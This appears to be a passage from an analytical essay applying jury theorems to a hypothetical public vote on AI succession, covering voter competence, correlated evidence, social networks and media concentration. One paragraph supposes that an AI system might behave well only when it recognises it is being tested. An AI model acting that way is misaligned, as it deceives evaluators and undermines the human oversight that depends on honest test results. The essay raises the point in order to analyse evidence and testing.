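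Suppose "yes" and "no" are initially equally likely to be correct, and the evidence about succession is equally likely to arise in either case. Each voter who sees it votes "yes" with probability 0.7. Specific competence is then 0.7 if "yes" is correct and 0.3 if "no" is correct. The two cases offset each other, as the paired easy and difficult problems did earlier, so the majority is right half the time whether there are three voters or a billion.

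The same holds for any distribution of specific competence that is symmetric around one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) mention this as an exceptional case in which the majority's reliability stays constant as the group grows. Such a distribution still counts as a tendency to competence, so a tendency to competence alone doesn't guarantee that a vote on succession would be more reliable than a coin toss.

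Symmetry can also describe an observer's ignorance. An official who has no idea whether the evidence helps or misleads people may treat any level of voter competence above one half as exactly as likely as the level equally far below it. The official then assigns probability one half to the majority being right, however many people vote. The electorate may in fact be almost always right or almost always wrong, but the official has no reason to favour either possibility.

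### When competence is unknown

Romaniega Sancho asks how likely Condorcet's conclusion is to hold if we start without evidence of voters' competence. In his model, he draws each voter's probability of being right separately at random from a distribution with an average of one half, such as one in which all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Given these probabilities, the votes are independent. He proves that Condorcet's conclusion then has probability zero, meaning that in almost every electorate, the probability of a correct majority does not approach one as voters are added.

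When average competence is one half, competent and incompetent voters largely cancel out. The remaining expected lead grows only with the square root of the number of voters. Random variation grows at the same rate, so the lead never outgrows it. If all values of competence are equally likely, any particular large electorate has only about a 1% chance of being more than 95% reliable.

The result holds even if a fixed share of voters is always right. If average competence is one half, there must be enough misinformed voters to offset the well-informed ones. So the errors of ignorant voters don't simply cancel out and leave the well-informed minority to decide the result, as people sometimes argue.

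In this model, the result depends on whether the distribution's average is even slightly above or below 0.5. If the average is 0.51, Condorcet's conclusion holds with probability one, but if it is 0.49, the majority of a large electorate is almost certainly wrong. Romaniega Sancho therefore calls the theorem a "double-edged sword" and argues that we need evidence of competence before relying on it.

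This extreme sensitivity comes from drawing each voter's competence separately, which lets individual differences average out. Shared evidence about AI would instead raise or lower most people's competence together. Suppose everyone has the same unknown competence. If all values are equally likely, Condorcet's conclusion holds with probability one half, compared with zero under separate draws. If the probability density instead rises linearly and the average competence is 0.51, this probability increases only to 0.515. A little evidence that people are competent would therefore justify much less trust in a succession vote than it would if competence were drawn separately.

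Romaniega Sancho also considers giving more competent voters extra weight. He proves that if the weights track competence closely enough, a weighted majority becomes almost certainly right, even when most voters are incompetent and no vote counts for less than one. Officials would have to measure competence to set the weights. They could test people's general reasoning, but to know whether good reasoners judge AI succession better, they would need the same record of past answers that nobody has.

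### Learning competence from the vote

Perhaps people don't need evidence of competence in advance, because the vote will supply it. *Learning juror competence* (Romeijn and Atkinson, 2011) gives a method for estimating competence from the votes. The method makes close results in small groups less convincing, but it changes little in a national vote. Romeijn and Atkinson prove that confidence in the winning side still approaches certainty as long as its lead grows faster than the square root of the number of voters. With 50 million voters, the square root is about 7,000. A lead of 7,000 votes would justify a confidence of 0.84, and a lead of 21,000, only 0.04% of the electorate, would justify more than 0.99.

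This confidence still depends on assuming that competence is at least one half. Suppose an official instead thinks there is a one-in-four chance that competence is below one half, with all values on each side of one half equally likely. After a decisive result in a large electorate, the official should be 75% confident that the winning side is right, whether it won 55% or 90% of the vote.

According to Goodin and Estlund, if a large electorate votes 60 to 40, average competence is about 0.6 or about 0.4, and we have to decide which is more believable. They suggest that people who generally trust others' judgment may find larger majorities more convincing. Such people could easily believe that voters were right 49% of the time, but would find 30% hard to believe.

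A trusting observer might expect specific competence to follow the Beta(6,3) distribution from the urn example, with an average of 2/3. If "yes" and "no" seemed equally likely to be correct before the vote, a 51% majority for succession would justify a confidence of only 0.53 that "yes" is correct, while a 70% majority would justify 0.93. An observer who expected people to be wrong as often as right would stay at 0.50 in both cases. The observers disagree because they started with different views about the voters, and they can't determine from the result which view was correct.

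A very large majority can make even a trusting observer suspicious. In 1964, about 98% of voting US senators supported the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military force in Vietnam. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that senators would be right 98% of the time, or only 2% of the time, on almost any political subject. They think it more plausible that the senators all relied on President Johnson's fabrications. In Dietrich's terms, the senators' general competence could have been ordinary while their specific competence on that resolution was close to zero. If 98% of people voted the same way on AI succession, a shared source would again be the most likely explanation, and we would have to judge that source to know whether they were right.

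## Could more independent sources of information make both premises hold?

If every voter had a separate source of evidence, no single source could mislead a majority. Several proposals would bring an electorate closer to this. A few would satisfy both premises of a jury theorem, while others would only make a large majority somewhat more reliable.

### Letting people run their own tests

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes chemists who each test a liquid for a certain molecule. Each chemist relies only on their own result, which is more likely to be right than wrong whether or not the molecule is there. If only the liquid's true composition links the results, the chemists are independent and competent given the state, and Condorcet's theorem applies to them. Each added chemist supplies new evidence, unlike an added juror, who only interprets the evidence the other jurors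 already have.

A hidden common cause could still spoil this. Suppose the test is right with probability 0.9 on most liquids, but with probability 0.2 on the one liquid in twenty that is very acidic. The majority of a large group of chemists is then right only 95% of the time, and repeating the test doesn't help. Now suppose half of them switch to another method that is right with probability 0.9 on all liquids, acidic or not. On acidic liquids, 55% of the chemists are now right, so the majority is almost always right as long as no liquid makes both methods unreliable.

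Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, call evidence like the chemists' a *generated signal*, which the fact in question produces with some random distortion. An *interpreted signal* is a prediction someone makes from the features they happen to look at, such as a car's age and mileage when guessing its value. They consider independence given the state a reasonable starting assumption for generated signals, but an unlikely one for interpreted signals.

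Wellman, Hong and Page (2012), in *The Structure of Signals*, trace the difference to the direction of causation. A car's features determine both its value and people's guesses about it, so fixing the value doesn't remove the links between the guesses. For yes-or-no predictions to be independent given the outcome, each person would have to see every relevant feature except one, and each would have to miss a different one, which they call very unrealistic. The predictions could be independent before we fix the outcome if everyone looked at a different, unrelated feature, but a billion voters would then need a billion unrelated facts about AI succession.

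A majority can be right less often than a single voter even when voters divide up the investigation and each does their part perfectly. Suppose succession is right only if three unrelated conditions all hold, and each holds with probability 0.8. A third of the voters investigate each condition and always judge it correctly. If their condition holds, there is a 0.64 probability that the other two also hold, so they vote "yes". Otherwise they vote "no". Each voter is then right 71% of the time, but the majority is right only 62% of the time, because two thirds of the electorate votes "yes" whenever exactly two conditions hold.

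These voters would always reach the right answer if each group reported on its own condition and officials combined the reports. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a similar rule, the *premise-based procedure*, in which a group votes on the premises of an argument and accepts whatever conclusion follows. It works well when people judge the premises better than the conclusion. Using it for succession would mean replacing the single yes-or-no question with several narrower ones.

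### Which parts of the succession question allow separate tests?

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* distinguishes information people can produce, for instance through experiments, from information they can only observe. According to the encyclopedia, unlimited independent evidence might be approximately realistic for the first kind, but the facts available for political decisions are usually limited.

Before a vote on AI succession, many groups could produce new evidence by designing their own experiments on how AI systems behave now, such as whether they follow instructions when nobody appears to be watching. But the groups would be testing the same few systems. If a system behaved well only when it recognised a test, every group could reach the same wrong conclusion. To detect this, some groups would have to use a different method, such as examining the system's internal workings.

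Separate tests of whether AI systems have experiences are harder to run. Researchers can produce new data about a system, but they need a theory to determine which data indicate experience. If they all relied on the same mistaken theory, more data wouldn't correct it.

Nobody can test how the future will turn out after succession. A thousand groups could simulate it, but a simulation is a prediction based on chosen assumptions, and the groups would probably share many of the same assumptions. Separate tests also can't settle whether people should prefer one future to another.

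Where separate tests are possible, they don't require a mass vote. If each tester is independently right with probability 0.6, a majority of 1,001 testers is almost certain to be right. Most citizens would read about the results rather than run tests themselves, so the reports would become a new common cause of their votes. Testing can therefore make both premises hold for a panel of testers on a factual question about present AI systems, but not for a national electorate voting on succession as a whole.

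### Keeping correlations local

Pivato's theorem requires only that the average covariance between voters vanish as the population grows and that voters stay competent enough, so they don't need separate evidence. Pivato holds the state fixed and averages the covariance over all pairs of voters. If two voters are each right with probability p, their covariance is ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between them.

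If this average shrinks to zero, the share of correct votes settles near the voters' average competence. Pivato's competence condition, Identification, requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong by a fixed margin in either state. If both conditions hold, the majority becomes almost certainly right.

This nearly resolves Dietrich's dilemma, because competence and covariance both refer to probabilities given the state, and voters only have to be close enough to independent on average.

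Social networks can meet the condition because people have few friends compared with the size of a country. Suppose only friends influence each other, and the covariance between two friends is at most M. The average covariance over all pairs is then at most M times the average number of friends, divided by n − 1. If the population doubles and people keep the same number of friends, this upper limit roughly halves.

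A few people can have vastly more connections than average without breaking the condition. In many real networks, the share of people with k connections falls roughly as 1/k^α, with α typically between 2 and 3. Pivato shows that the average number of connections stays finite as long as α exceeds 2.

Influence that travels beyond friends is more dangerous because it reaches more people at each step, even as it weakens. If everyone passes an opinion to three new people, the number reached triples at each step, so Pivato's result requires the covariance to fall to less than a third of its previous value each time. In a network like a city grid, where people mostly know their neighbours, the number of people at a given distance grows much more slowly, and any steady percentage fall is enough. By contrast, if everyone in a country of 100 million had 150 friends and friends' circles hardly overlapped,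 almost everyone would be within four steps of everyone else.

Pivato also models deliberation by letting each voter replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. The theorem's conclusion still holds if there is a fixed limit on each person's total influence, which is the sum of the weights that everyone gives to that person's opinion. Someone whose opinion gets a weight of 0.2 from each of ten friends has a total influence of 2 on them. A commentator whose opinion gets a weight of only 0.01 from each of 100 million people has a total influence of a million, and it would grow with the audience.

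A source that reaches a fixed share of the population breaks the covariance condition for the same reason. Suppose 30% of voters watch one broadcaster, which creates a covariance of 0.05 between any two viewers' votes. The probability that two randomly chosen voters both watch it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the broadcaster adds 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045 to the average covariance. This amount does not shrink as the number of voters grows.

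If each voter's competence is 0.6, Ladha's bound then guarantees only that the majority of a large electorate is right with probability at least 0.69. If the broadcaster instead had only a million viewers among 100 million voters, it would add 0.000005 to the average covariance, and the guarantee would rise to 0.9995. A local newspaper can therefore be as persuasive as a national one but lower the guarantee much less, because fewer voters read it.

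If the condition fails, Pivato's guarantee no longer applies, but the majority can still be right. For example, if 30% of voters always followed a mistaken broadcaster and the rest were each independently right with probability 0.75, the copying threshold for opinion leaders implies that a large electorate would still almost certainly be right.

Pivato doubts that modern democracies satisfy his assumptions. His network model treats friendships as given, but people often choose friends who already agree with them, which can create echo chambers. Concentrated media ownership can also leave most voters with very few independent sources. He adds that belief in the theorem could undermine it, because voters who expect the crowd to be right have less reason to inform themselves. By contrast, the people who guessed the ox's weight at Galton's fair had entered a betting pool, so each had a personal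 reason to be accurate.

If views about AI spread only through local conversation, both premises would come close enough to holding under Pivato's theorem. In a real succession vote, though, neighbours would often be discussing the same announcement from an AI company, and local discussion wouldn't remove the covariance that the announcement had created.

### Dividing voters among several sources

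If voters can't avoid sources with mass audiences, they could at least follow different ones. Suppose the electorate consists of equal blocs, each bloc votes as its source recommends, and each source is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. With three sources, the majority is right if at least two of them are, which has probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

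With five sources, it is right if at least three of them are right, which has probability 0.837. The number of sources now matters in the way the number of voters did in Condorcet's theorem. Reaching 0.99 confidence, which might be necessary for an irreversible choice, would take 31 independent sources if an observer judged only by their usual reliability.

These gains depend on how voters divide among the sources. If more than half of them follow one source, the majority is right exactly when that source is, so the majority's reliability stays at 0.70 even if the remaining voters follow a hundred other sources. This is an extreme case of what Dietrich and Spiekermann warn about, the overcounting of widespread evidence. A source can also reduce the gains with a smaller audience. If one of five sources has 40% of the voters, about the BBC's share of British online news traffic, and the other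 four have 15% each, the electorate's reliability is 0.77, slightly lower than with three equal sources.

As with copying an expert, a choice that helps each voter can make the majority less reliable. Suppose one of three equally followed sources improves to being right 80% of the time, while the other two stay at 70%. The majority is then right 82.6% of the time, but would be right only 80% of the time if everyone switched to the better source.

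An observer who knows how the sources split can judge more precisely how much to trust the result. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* considers 14 independent advisers who are each right with probability 0.7. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the advisers split 8 to 6. When competence is known, only the size of the lead matters. A split of two to one or three to two among sources of this competence on AI succession therefore justifies a confidence of just 0.70, the same as a single source, regardless of how many voters rely on each source.

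So far the sources have been independent. Suppose instead that they all take their facts from one origin, such as a developer's tests of its own model. The origin points to the right answer with probability 0.75, and each source independently interprets it correctly with probability 0.9. Each source is still right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so someone who checked the sources one at a time would notice no difference. The table compares the reliability of a large electorate in the two cases.

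| Equally followed sources | Sources with separate origins | Sources with one shared origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 31 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Adding sources corrects mistakes of interpretation but can't correct for a misleading origin that they share, as in Dietrich and List's jury. The correlation between any two sources is 0.57, so the effective number of independent sources stays below two, however many are added.

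Adding origins would help more than adding outlets. If three independent origins were each right with probability 0.75, and each reached a third of the electorate through many outlets, the majority would be right 84% of the time. For AI succession, this would mean giving several outside laboratories enough access to AI systems to do their own research, rather than having more newspapers report the developers' findings. The laboratories would also need different methods, or they could all be wrong together. Asking several chatbots has the same weakness, because models from different companies often share errors.

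Pivato suggests that governments should do much more to prevent concentrated ownership of radio, television and print media. But this wouldn't be enough to restore independence under his covariance condition. With k equal blocs that each follow a separate source, the average covariance is about 0.21/k, which approaches zero only if the number of independent sources keeps growing with the population. Adding sources makes the electorate more reliable, but a society with five sources, or even fifty, still has blocs of voters who are right or wrong together.

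### When influences cancel out

Common causes don't always make votes dependent. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit Estlund with pointing out that votes can satisfy the classical independence premise even when voters share influences or affect one another's votes, because the effects may cancel out. They accept that this is logically possible but call it "exceedingly rare", especially with many voters.

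Estlund's opinion leaders show why the number of voters matters. In the earlier example, voters judged best on their own when the leader was wrong. Their votes were independent only because each voter copied the leader exactly one time in five, which made each voter as likely to be right whether the leader was right or wrong. If two voters copied at any other rates, their competence would vary with the leader's success, and their votes would be dependent. For votes to be independent in an electorate of 100 million, at most one person could depart from the exact rate.

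However, a large majority can be reliable without exact cancellation. In this example, if everyone copied at the same rate, a rate between zero and one third would keep each voter's specific competence above one half, whether the leader was right or wrong. The majority of a large electorate would then almost always be right, even though its votes were slightly correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann's reply rules out relying on full independence, but not on a rough balance between influences. Rival audiences that make opposite errors could also provide this balance.

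Deliberation might also help, although people usually expect it to increase dependence. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that it can reduce dependence by weakening other common causes, such as the temperature of the room. Discussing AI succession could similarly make voters less susceptible to a slogan they had all heard. The overall effect would depend on how strongly the discussion itself pushed them in one direction.

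Exact cancellation would restore both premises if the voters were also competent, and a rough balance could make the majority reliable without restoring independence. But an organiser can't create either just by giving both sides equal airtime. If the shared evidence already leads most voters to the wrong answer, two equally persuasive campaigns may not change that. To correct the error, the organiser would have to strengthen the side that is right, and so would need to know which side that is.
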